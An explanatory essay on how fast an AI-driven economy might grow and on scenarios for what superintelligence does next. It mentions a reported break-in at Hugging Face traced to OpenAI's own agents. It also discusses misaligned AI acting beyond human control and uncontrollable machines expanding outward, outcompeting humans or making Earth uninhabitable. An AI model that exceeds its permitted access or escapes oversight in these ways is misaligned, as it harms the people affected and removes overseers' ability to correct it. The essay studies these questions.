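Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each unit of yearly output, A gives the goods that production uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the stock of equipment and buildings needed. All output left after Ax and Dx goes into expansion.

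As an example with invented numbers, suppose an economy makes a single product. It spends 40 cents of every dollar of output on materials and repairs, and needs 90 cents' worth of equipment for each dollar of yearly output. If it invests the remaining 60 cents, it can grow at a rate of 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67 a year, and double in roughly a year.

The real tables also give about a year, with no new science beyond the AI itself. Construction delays lengthen this to "well under two years". If people consumed half the output and reinvested the rest, both production and consumption would double every 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years at today's production costs. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips would not change the growth rate much, because they are a small part of total output.

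Present economies grow more slowly because extra factories are useless without workers to run them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. When an economy can manufacture its own workers, reinvesting far more becomes profitable. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Binder argues that competition would make it hard for anybody to reinvest less. The change would still take time, because today's factories mostly produce the wrong things. In Binder's model of the transition, total output takes several years to double, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Economists have other reasons to expect delays, such as slow adoption and tasks that are hard to automate. These objections concern the start of the growth more than its top speed, and Binder answers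 some of them.

Energy sets a separate limit on how fast power capacity can grow. The energy payback time of a solar panel, or of a whole power system, is the time it takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. If that time is T, power capacity cannot grow at a rate faster than 1/T, however cheap everything else becomes, so each doubling takes at least about 0.69 × T. Binder puts the payback time at about 1.6 years for a US economy that ran on today's utility-scale solar panels, so each doubling would take at least 13 months.

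Most of a present-day solar panel's mass protects it from decades of weather. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, newer panels would far outnumber existing ones long before those grew old, so durability would be wasted. Binder therefore designs a solar power system, including storage and transmission lines, to last one year. Its payback time is about ten days, and allowing for transport and the factories that make it raises the doubling time to between ten days and a month. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) summarises the result as a power system that could double on the scale of weeks. This is a bound on the energy supply, not a forecast for the economy, because robots and computer chips depend on much longer supply chains that may not be able to grow as fast.

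*The industrial explosion* estimates a similar starting speed by rougher methods, then allows for improvements in technology. In its first stage, which needs hardly any robots, AI systems direct human workers through phones and sensors, bring their productivity closer to that of the best workers, and organise their firms better. Office workers also move into manual jobs. The essay estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold in this way before human limits stop further growth.

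The next stage is fully automatic robot factories. US manufacturing produces about half the value of its equipment each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. According to the essay, better management by AI should reduce this to about a year or less. As the factories gain experience, robots become cheaper to make, and the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the robot population. The final stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything and physical capacity might double in days or weeks.

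The evidence for that last speed is biological. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so self-copying machines with brains can multiply that fast. But factories would also have to make computer chips and smelt aluminium, which animals do not. The step from animals to factories is the weakest part of the essay, which is by its own description a rough research note.

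### Forty-four doublings

The Sun's output is about 1.9 × 10¹³ times humanity's present energy use, and log₂(1.9 × 10¹³) is about 44. If energy use grew in step with output, the time to a full Dyson swarm would depend on how long each of these doublings took:

| Growth | Doubling time | Time for 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent a year, Dyson's rate | 70 years | about 3,000 years |
| 3 per cent a year | 23 years | about 1,000 years |
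| Automated economy without fossil fuels | about 2 years | 88 years |
| Automated economy, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 73 years |
| Automated economy, all output reinvested | 1 year | 44 years |
| Growth that accelerates with experience | 1 year, falling to 2 weeks | about 7 years |

The seven-year figure is based on the middle of the range in *The industrial explosion*. It assumes that the first three doublings take a year each and that the doubling time then halves after every three doublings until it reaches two weeks. Nobody has shown that machines could sustain this growth, but the figure explains why some people who expect a fast takeoff talk about a Dyson swarm within a decade.

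Most errors in the inputs hardly change the result. If the swarm had to be ten times larger, or the economy started ten times smaller, building the swarm would take only three or four more doublings. The result depends mainly on how long a doubling takes and on whether the same growth can continue through all 44.

The second condition is much harder to defend. After thirteen doublings, energy use would already match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so at least 31 of the 44 doublings would have to happen in space. Binder's tables record how American firms made things in 2017, with air, water, gravity and thousands of suppliers who could deliver by lorry. They are good evidence for the first few doublings, but they don't cover industry in space, such as a steelworks on Mercury.

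The space industry would also have to be almost completely self-sufficient. If a millionth of the swarm's mass had to come from Earth, perhaps because only factories here could make the chips, lifting it out of Earth's gravity would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about 17,000 years. So the factory on Mercury would have to make its own electronics, lubricants, bearings and spare parts, and the machines that make them, from whatever the planet contains.

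Technology companies have proposed putting data centres in orbit because solar panels in a suitable orbit receive sunlight almost without interruption. A one-gigawatt station, about the size of a large power plant, would need roughly two square kilometres of panels if they were as efficient as Armstrong and Sandberg assume. Its power would have to double about 58 times to match the Sun's output. The main difference from a Dyson swarm, though, is that satellites built on Earth and launched by rocket cannot help to make more satellites, so their number grows only as fast as factories and launch sites on Earth allow. A plant on the Moon or an asteroid that could make most of its own parts would be a much bigger step towards a swarm, even if it produced very little power.

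### The missing estimates

Nobody knows how long it would take to develop such a plant, and Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, complains that almost nobody has tried to find out. As an example of the usual forecast, it cites Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk and expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop, within a year or two, "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI, once it automates AI research, could quickly become far more capable than human experts. But the forecast also assumes that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding these technologies back, and Epoch AI has seen little work that tests this.

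Economic forecasts are not enough, because a hundredfold rise in world output would not show whether anybody could reach the stars. Epoch AI also regards comparisons with fruit flies as weak evidence on their own. It proposes that researchers define one technology precisely, specify the number of AI workers, their speed of thought and the equipment they control, and then estimate how long the work would take. Epoch AI praises Armstrong and Sandberg for their engineering detail, but they did not state their assumptions about AI. The only public example it can think of that has both is Binder's solar power system, which is very different from a factory on Mercury.

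This kind of study has sometimes worked. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples from the successes. Tsiolkovsky also could not have used his equation to predict the 41-year delay, which depended on pumps, alloys, guidance systems and a war. A superintelligence could probably design such parts far faster than people did, but it would still have to build prototypes, run them until they wore out, and wait for spacecraft to reach Mercury.

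The time needed for that testing could matter more than any of the doubling times. If superintelligent engineers needed ten years to put a self-sufficient factory on Mercury, Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule would complete a swarm within about half a century of the takeoff. If they needed two hundred years, several generations would live and die after the singularity with no swarm around the Sun.

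## Why ordinary life might go on

Many people who take AI seriously doubt that it will overturn life on Earth within a few years, though it could do so even if no swarm surrounds the Sun for centuries. They think a technology changes the world only as fast as people and firms can adopt it and laws can adjust, and that a cleverer technology does little to speed this up. If they are right, then in the decades after the first very capable AI, either daily life would change little or the economy would change a great deal while humans stayed in charge. These are the first two outcomes on the scale.

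### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote a well-known account of a singularity that people live through comfortably. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he says that the takeoff has started and that so far it is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families, playing games and swimming in lakes.

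He does expect rapid change, though. He thinks whole classes of jobs will disappear, and that AI may fit a decade of research into a year or even a month. If people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots might then run the mines, lorries and factories that make more robots, which is the basic idea of the industrial explosion. He can imagine people solving high-energy physics one year and beginning to colonise space the next. But he expects the experience to feel gentle, because people soon take each wonder for granted and exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

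But growth can be smooth and still too fast for people to plan for. If output doubles every 23 years, the economy grows to about 1.4 times its size during a child's twelve years at school. If it doubles every year, the economy grows to 4,096 times its size, and nobody could have planned her lessons for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that loving our families and swimming in lakes is a low bar for saying that life has not changed wildly, since people loved their families in the Middle Ages too.

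Altman also attaches two conditions. Developers must first solve the alignment problem, which means making sure AI systems pursue what people really want over the long term. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee this. Developers must then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman was looking past superintelligence and thinking about "the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade.

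### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to bring slow change. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies although both transformed the world. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

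They divide technical change into stages. Invention produces methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Then, in early diffusion, individuals learn to use the product, for instance to make simple apps for themselves, as Narayanan illustrates in slides for a World Bank conference. In late diffusion, organisations and laws adapt, which often requires many people to agree. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their central claim that the speed of human, organisational and institutional change limits diffusion.

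Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work around it. Prospect reports two of the pair's examples from AI. Systems that predict sepsis often fail in real hospital wards, and self-driving cars have taken far longer than their makers expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

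Some barriers have nothing to do with the quality of the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. They add that competition can cancel the gains. If lawyers on both sides of a case can draft twice as many documents, both have more to read and the case is no closer to a verdict.

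Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot remove these limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the machine. Their forecast of slow change therefore doesn't depend on AI research stalling, and they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. This means the rapid progress since 2025 doesn't count against their view, but also that no benchmark result could support it. The evidence for or against it has to come from how firms, professions and governments behave.

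They have since been more explicit about how their argument might fail. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement). He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he says the economic transformation is decades away. *At a glance*, the pair's essay index, includes a June 2026 argument that coding agents will not replace software engineers and an August report, based on two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

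*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to the truth than their opponents about the labour market of 2035, but calls this the wrong question. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory gives a reason to expect a familiar 2035 but no forecast for 2100. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

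### How the slowest task sets the pace

Economists have a simple way to express the effect of a bottleneck. Suppose that finishing a product requires many tasks, none of which can stand in for another. AI takes over tasks that used to fill a share a of the working time, and does them k times faster. Output per worker then rises by a factor of:

S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

S cannot exceed 1/(1 − a), however large k becomes. If AI does 95 per cent of the work instantly and at no cost, an hour's work shrinks to three minutes, so the same workers can produce at most 20 times as much.

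| Share of the work AI does | Output if AI is ten times faster | Output if AI is instant and free |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80 per cent | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95 per cent | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 times | 100 times |

When AI can do only half of the work, making the AI vastly faster raises output only from 1.8 times the old level to twice that level. This is the strongest reason to think that a superintelligence in a data centre might add less to the economy than expected. The same table shows that the limit on output rises quickly as AI learns the remaining tasks.

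The formula overstates AI's effect on output in one respect, because it assumes that every worker whose task is automated can move immediately to the remaining tasks. In the short run, a shortage of one skill can keep output almost unchanged. Suppose AI takes over everything in a hospital except surgery, which accounts for one working hour in 20. The clerks and radiographers can't perform surgery, so the hospital can't treat more surgical patients than before until it has trained more surgeons.

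Waiting is a different kind of limit. If a medicine takes ten years to reach patients, and nine of those go on trials and approval, instant research would save only one year. But a company could put many more medicines through trials at the same time, and after nine years patients would have many new treatments at once.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, used a related calculation in 2024 to argue that AI would bring modest gains over the next ten years. For small changes, the rise in productivity is roughly the share of the economy's work that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on that work. He estimated that AI could profitably do about 4.6 per cent of the work and would cut its cost by about 14 per cent, which would raise productivity by less than 0.7 per cent over the decade. Extra investment would bring the rise in output to around 1 per cent.

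Damon Binder, whose estimate of a yearly doubling appeared in the last section, objects in AI Frontiers that a figure of this size comes from essentially assuming that AI's abilities stay at their 2023 level for ten years. The objection is fair, and it concerns the inputs more than the method. If AI could do half of all work and halve its cost, the same multiplication would give 25 per cent over a decade, or a little over 2 per cent a year. That would be a historic boom, but most people would still recognise their own lives. The growth Binder expects would require AI to do nearly all work.

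### Cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that progress in one part of an economy makes the rest more expensive, an effect known as cost disease. Machines let a factory worker produce far more than a century ago, but a string quartet still needs four players for the same number of minutes. Orchestras and schools must still raise wages as factories do, or their staff will leave, so the price of their work rises relative to the price of goods.

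Work that machines don't speed up can limit growth across the whole economy. Suppose everyone buys one unit of goods for every unit of care, and each takes an hour of work. If machines then make goods ten times faster but care still takes an hour, one unit of each takes 1.1 hours instead of two, so people can have about 1.8 times as much of both. Care rises from half of all spending to 91 per cent. If goods then became free, people could have only another tenth more of both.

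As automation succeeds, the work machines don't do makes up a growing share of the economy. Machines might never take over some of this work, because customers want a person to do it. Altman makes the same point when he writes that people naturally care what other people think and do, and don't care much about machines. If he is right, teachers, nurses, performers and priests could keep well-paid work in a world full of superhuman machines, and measured economic output might grow quite slowly.

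### What firms and programmers report

Evidence from companies mostly fits the slow view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three, which implies slightly fewer workers. These are executives' impressions, and for much of the three years they looked back on, AI could not yet carry out extended tasks by itself.

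Jobs that seemed exposed to AI have also held up. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose work is largely reading images. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot yet fully perform any job that existed in 2022, even a translator's.

AI has gone furthest in programming, but measurements of its effect there conflict. An influential 2025 study by METR, an institute that tests AI systems, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. In METR's survey of early 2026, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers estimated their own gain at about four times, and the company reports that each of its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The trend is clearly upwards.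 But lines of code are only an input to useful software, and people judge their own speed poorly.

The growth of the AI industry is harder to reconcile with slow change. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though Anthropic is among the exceptions. A business that earned a thousandth of the world's output and kept tripling would account for all of it in a little over six years, so growth like this must slow soon unless AI transforms the economy. Revenue probably also understates AI's benefit. When online experiments asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots, the amounts added up to far more than the companies earn.

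The two sides interpret the speed of AI adoption differently. Binder says people have taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that people can have access to a tool without changing how they work. A survey found that most American doctors use AI, but the uses counted included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

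Their most striking figure supports the opposite conclusion just as well. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users tried one on any given day. Use rose sharply after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so a change to a menu removed much of a barrier that had looked like stubborn habit.

### Can AI research feed itself?

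Slow adoption of AI in the rest of the economy need not slow AI research, because a company can use its AI to develop the next one without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it. Narayanan admits that recursive self-improvement might upset his framework, so it matters whether the process is strong enough to produce runaway improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and computer chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

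r × e × c > 1

Here r measures how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. It is estimated at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year recently. The proportional gain in research effort when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, is e. The last quantity, c, measures how much that score rises as algorithms improve. It is about 6.5, so tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points. These values require e to be at least 0.15, which means each extra point must make research about 15 per cent more productive.

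To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, studies had not shown that AI helped engineers. If it now gives them the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff report, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. On these numbers, AI speeds up research, but progress still depends on ever more chips and people.

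Both percentages are uncertain. The threshold relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of ten times a year. That would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent. But they think the fourfold gain behind the 9 per cent is very likely an overestimate. With the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey, each point brought only about 4 per cent, below both thresholds. The average over 16 points may also hide a steeper recent rise, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

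There are signs of such a rise, though the examples here all come from companies that build AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has announced that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

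Even runaway self-improvement could be limited to a narrow range of abilities. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and making code run efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in algorithms could accelerate in this way while progress in the broader abilities that matter to most employers did not, perhaps for lack of data. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if they were wrong about self-improvement.

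A narrow runaway might also stall because the parts of the work that AI can't improve would limit progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power. If AI eliminates the computing power needed for one, training becomes twice as efficient, but further gains have to come from the other. The result is a growth spurt that would look impressive for a year but have little effect on the long-run trend, unless AI learns to improve the second process as well.

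### Which delays would last

Binder accepts that such obstacles exist but denies that they would preserve the present economy. He argues that nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years of slow adoption hardly matter. He also expects its arrival to resemble an influx of skilled workers, who can fit into existing firms, more than the spread of cars or trains, which needed new roads and tracks. This is a good answer to the problem of reorganising work but a weaker one to rules about who may do the work, since a skilled foreign doctor who could fit into a hospital still needs a licence.

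Binder replies to the 20-fold limit that 20-fold growth is enormous. If people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and by the time output has grown 20-fold, somebody will probably have automated that task too. The economy would reach the limit in a little over four years if it doubled every year, compared with a century at 3 per cent growth. The prediction that the last task will be automated is a guess that Binder's tables cannot support, and he admits that he has tried and failed to automate his own job. But his argument depends very little on that guess. Raising the whole world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take somewhat more than ten times today's physical output, so economic life would already be far from ordinary by the time this bottleneck stopped growth.

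Binder also separates physical output from the value of everything people buy. Cost disease may make babysitters and singers expensive, but machines that build machines need construction, machining and assembly instead. In the example of goods and care, growth stalled because people wanted the two in fixed proportions. A government that wanted weapons, or a company that wanted data centres, would not have to buy an hour of nursing with each one. Cost disease could therefore keep many people in familiar jobs while the amount of machinery doubled every year or two, and it would not prevent a Dyson swarm.

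Several of the obstacles look temporary. People get used to new tools, developers fix clumsy products, and shortages of surgeons or robots end once somebody trains or builds more. AI might learn the remaining tasks, as it has learned many that seemed safe from automation. Together, these delays could last ten or twenty years, long enough for one generation to finish its working life in a recognisable world. Physical testing will always delay each new product, but it doesn't limit how many people can test at once.

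Other obstacles last as long as people maintain them. A country can require a human judge to pass sentence or a human doctor to answer for a treatment, however good the machines become. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The US government also briefly placed export controls on one of Anthropic's models days after its release. Binder replies that the profits would tempt some other state or country to allow what others block. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction, and do not claim that these limits will hold by themselves. They write that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI.

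All these obstacles slow people's adoption of AI, so they don't restrain an AI that can act without being adopted. A misaligned AI, whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want, would not need hospitals to adopt it before it acted. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can keep control of AI without first solving alignment, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. In July 2026, OpenAI traced a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to OpenAI's own agents, which suggests that control is harder than they thought.

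## Machines that turn inward or leave

An AI that nobody could control might still leave people alone if it grew mostly in places and on materials that people do not use. Several writers think a superintelligence would do this of its own accord. They describe machines that withdraw into ever better computing or leave for space, while the human world carries on.

### Hutter's outsiders

Marcus Hutter, then at the Australian National University, gave the most careful description of a singularity that bypasses people. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world, on computers that keep improving. He calls these minds insiders, and he calls ordinary humans who watch without taking part outsiders.

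In an inward explosion, the insiders improve their fixed stock of computers until they reach what Hutter calls computronium, the best computer physics allows per unit of matter. At first outsiders can follow events by recording them and playing them back slowly, but the recordings fall further behind, and eventually no instrument can keep up. Outsiders can then measure only coarse properties, such as heat. Hutter doubts they would still connect what they saw with intelligence, and compares the view to that of a black hole "watched from a safe distance".

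The insiders could slow down and talk to people, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount. Implants would not solve this for long, because the artificial part of an enhanced brain would grow until the biological part was unnecessary, and its owner would have become an insider.

Hutter supports this with an argument about information. An efficient society has good reasons to compress its data, and compression works by removing patterns. A text that repeats one word a million times, for example, can shrink to that word and an instruction to repeat it. Once every pattern is gone, the data look exactly like random noise. An outsider who tapped the insiders' messages might therefore find them more and more random as the society became more intelligent.

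This applies to what the machines think and send, but not to what they do. If the insiders designed medicines or power stations, outsiders could judge their intelligence by the results. Hutter himself expects factory robots to build the computers from the insiders' blueprints, so people would at least see "some massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter". An intelligence explosion would go unnoticed only if it had very little effect on the outside world.

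The insiders might not notice it either. If their minds and their virtual surroundings sped up together, life would feel the same to them, except that the outside world would seem to slow down. Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit that humans are already close to. He thinks this unlikely, but if it were true, outsiders could watch a slowed-down recording and understand it.

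An outward explosion is much worse for outsiders, because they have to compete with the spreading machines for resources. Since the machines are cleverer, outsiders' only option is probably to flee. Even that would become impossible if the machines' expansion approached the speed of light, as it eventually could.

Even an inward explosion is safe only if the fixed stock of matter it uses excludes what people live on. Hutter says that turning our whole planet into computronium would come reasonably close to a true singularity. The Earth is also a fixed amount of matter, but converting all of it would leave nobody outside to observe the explosion.

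### Reasons to go elsewhere

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, gives a simple reason for AI to look beyond the Earth. In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said AIs would realise that most resources are not in "our thin film of biosphere" but in space, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expected an AI civilisation to start expanding this century and to cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. The AIs would travel as radio signals, at the speed of light. (Something would first have to carry a receiver to each star, and that journey would be slower.)

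Schmidhuber did not promise that the AIs would leave the Earth alone. He told his audience that humans would not remain "the crown of creation", but could still find beauty in being part of a grander process.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) describes machines leaving the Earth largely because of human law. He expects that by about 2050 robot companies will do all the necessary work, while human voters tax them and live on the proceeds, as if on a pension that starts at birth. High taxes on large, dangerous plants would drive the companies off the Earth. The companies would also have to keep inventing things to win human customers, and research on the scale this requires is cheaper and safer in space.

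Some people would leave as well. Moravec would let those who stay on Earth, a garden "reserved for the meek", perfect their bodies within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more, such as conversion into a robot, would have to give up the legal status of a human being, including the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive enough money for a homestead in space. Moravec calls both these people and the space divisions of failed companies "Exes".

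Moravec acknowledges that such neighbours would be dangerous. The Exes start out as companies with laws built into their software, but they redesign themselves without human voters to supervise them, so those laws gradually lose their force. They also compete harder than anyone on Earth, and one that falls behind "is likely to be eaten". Moravec suggests that law-abiding companies might have to provide a planetary defence, but he expects the frontier to develop faster than the Earth's tame economy, so the defenders would keep falling further behind the potential attackers.

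He adds that machines have a physical reason to move to space, because electronics, optics and moving parts work well in a sunlit vacuum that would kill living things. Earth is indeed a poor place for computers in some ways. Water and oxygen corrode metal, night and clouds interrupt solar power, and in a large enough economy waste heat would be another reason to leave.

At a smaller scale, the Earth has advantages. Air and water carry heat away from a data centre, whereas in a vacuum heat can leave only as radiation. A surface at 27°C radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt computing station in space would need about a square kilometre of cooling panels, even if they radiated from both sides. The Earth also already has mines, factories and power lines. Machines therefore have good reasons to stay while they are still growing, and the Earth's poor fit becomes a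 reason to leave only after they have grown enormous.

### As if it had never happened

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a split so complete that people might come to feel superintelligence "never happened". The post argues that a superintelligence would want things that humans have no use for, such as "hyperwaffles", a joke name for something people could not understand. Trade among the machines would soon become too fast and complex for people to join, and the machines would move to orbital platforms, the deep ocean or asteroids. Humans would still need food, care and company, so they would keep trading with one another, perhaps in a more local and old-fashioned economy.

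On this view, trying to keep the AI inside the human economy is the greatest risk, because if people prevented it from using other resources, it would have to compete with them for the ones they need.

Such a world would combine features of the first and third outcomes on the scale. Daily life would be familiar and people would run their own affairs, but they could not stop or redirect the machines.

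Readers of the post objected that even if a mature superintelligence had no use for the Earth, people would have to survive the period in which it was finding that out. One reader suggested that it might block out the Sun for "a year or ten" to get the computing power it needed to learn how to do without the planet. The poster agreed that this period would be extremely dangerous, and described separation as a possible end state without claiming that the path to it would be safe. The poster also agreed that people would have no good reason to build such an AI, since it would bring them little benefit and might kill them as it left.

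A machine with a strange goal, such as making hyperwaffles, would still need energy and matter, and at first it would probably use much the same kinds as people do. Another reader pointed out that people have satisfied their higher values through vast amounts of farming and strip-mining. Mathematicians still need food, even though mathematics means nothing to a bacterium. The poster conceded that separation would fail if the AI ran short of resources early on, or if its goals required something that people also needed.

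The poster replied that the Earth has only 0.0003 per cent of the solar system's mass, so people could gain time by making it slightly harder to take apart than everything else. But nearly all the rest of the mass is in the Sun, where it would be hard to use for building. The Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky inner planets.

### Ever smaller and denser

The futurist John Smart thinks advanced minds will give up expansion. *The Transcension Hypothesis* (Smart, 2011) proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing, until it reaches something like a black hole and disappears from view. The Earth would have to shrink to less than two centimetres across to become a black hole.

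Smart argues partly by analogy with embryos. Most changes in living things are unpredictable, but a small set of genes, which he puts at 2 to 5 per cent in complex organisms, guides every member of a species through the same stages. Smart suggests that the universe develops in a similar way. The details of each civilisation would be unpredictable, but nearly all would pass through the same stages and end by turning inward. The rare ones that stayed in ordinary space would be "developmental failures".

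Smart also argues from history. Matter was once spread throughout the universe. The most complex things then appeared in galaxies, later around particular stars, then on planets' surfaces, and most recently in cities. Smart expects intelligent machines to occupy a still smaller space. He accepts that life sometimes spreads outwards, as when it colonised the land, but regards such expansions as limited episodes.

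The speed of light gives him some support. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would wait the equivalent of 18 hours for a signal to reach the other side of the Earth, and nearly 16 years for one to reach the Sun. Very fast minds that wanted to work together would therefore have a reason to stay close to one another.

But a very dense computer might still draw resources from across a solar system, just as a city covers little ground but draws food, metal and fuel from all over the world. The comparison with embryos is also weak. Embryos develop predictably because their ancestors reproduced and passed on their genes, and nobody has found evidence that universes do this. Smart writes that the hypothesis may be impossible to prove with today's science. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) still holds that "our destiny is density", and adds that advanced intelligence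 becomes more ethical as it becomes more complex. He admits that there is little science for or against such beliefs.

Even if Smart is right, the people who stay behind might not be safe. He expects intelligent robots to colonise the solar system soon, so the turn inward could begin with the kind of expansion that Hutter considers a threat. He also proposes a test for astronomers. *The transcension hypothesis*, the version published in *Acta Astronautica* in 2012, predicts that when a civilisation passes through its singularity, telescopes will lose sight of its planet and atmosphere as well as its radio signals. That would be odd if people were still living on the planet. Smart hopes that people will increasingly choose to merge with the machines, and this hope does not depend on the Earth surviving as a home for those who refuse.

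### Going to space without leaving Earth

Unlike a family that emigrates, an AI could both leave Earth and stay, because software can be in two places at once. It could send one copy of itself to the asteroids and keep another working on Earth, and neither would get in the other's way.

Schmidhuber's figure for sunlight shows where most of the energy is, but not which energy a machine would use first. People have long known that the asteroids contain enormous amounts of metal, yet they mine it in Australia because that is nearer. A superintelligence would find space travel much easier than people do, but it would also find it easier to mine, process seawater and cover land with solar panels. If it started on Earth, it would probably use the Earth's materials to build whatever took it elsewhere.

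Machines could make the Earth uninhabitable without using up the planet. Humans depend on a thin layer of soil, water and air, and people have wiped out many species by changing such conditions without meaning them any harm. Machines that covered most of the farmland with solar panels could starve people long before they had noticeably reduced the Earth's mass.

This does not prove that they would. A machine with ample resources might take great care of the one planet known to have life, but the abundance of space alone would not make it careful.

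### What would keep an explosion inward

Hutter observes that computing now grows both inward and outward, because people make better computers and also make more of them. He expects the balance to depend on outside constraints, since expansion usually takes the easiest route. People have lately explored virtual worlds more than new places, partly because the only new places left are the deep sea and space, which are expensive to reach. Machines might likewise stay where they are as long as improving their computers is easier than adding more.

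That could not last for ever, because once the insiders had reached computronium, they could get more computing only from more matter. They might reach this point quickly. Hutter quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of research, and that the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, but by then the researchers think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total time is:

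2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

This series would fit infinitely many doublings into four years, which is physically impossible, and building factories and running experiments would slow the process further. But anything resembling the series would still end the inward phase within years or decades. A singularity that began inward would then turn outward unless the machines were content with what they had.

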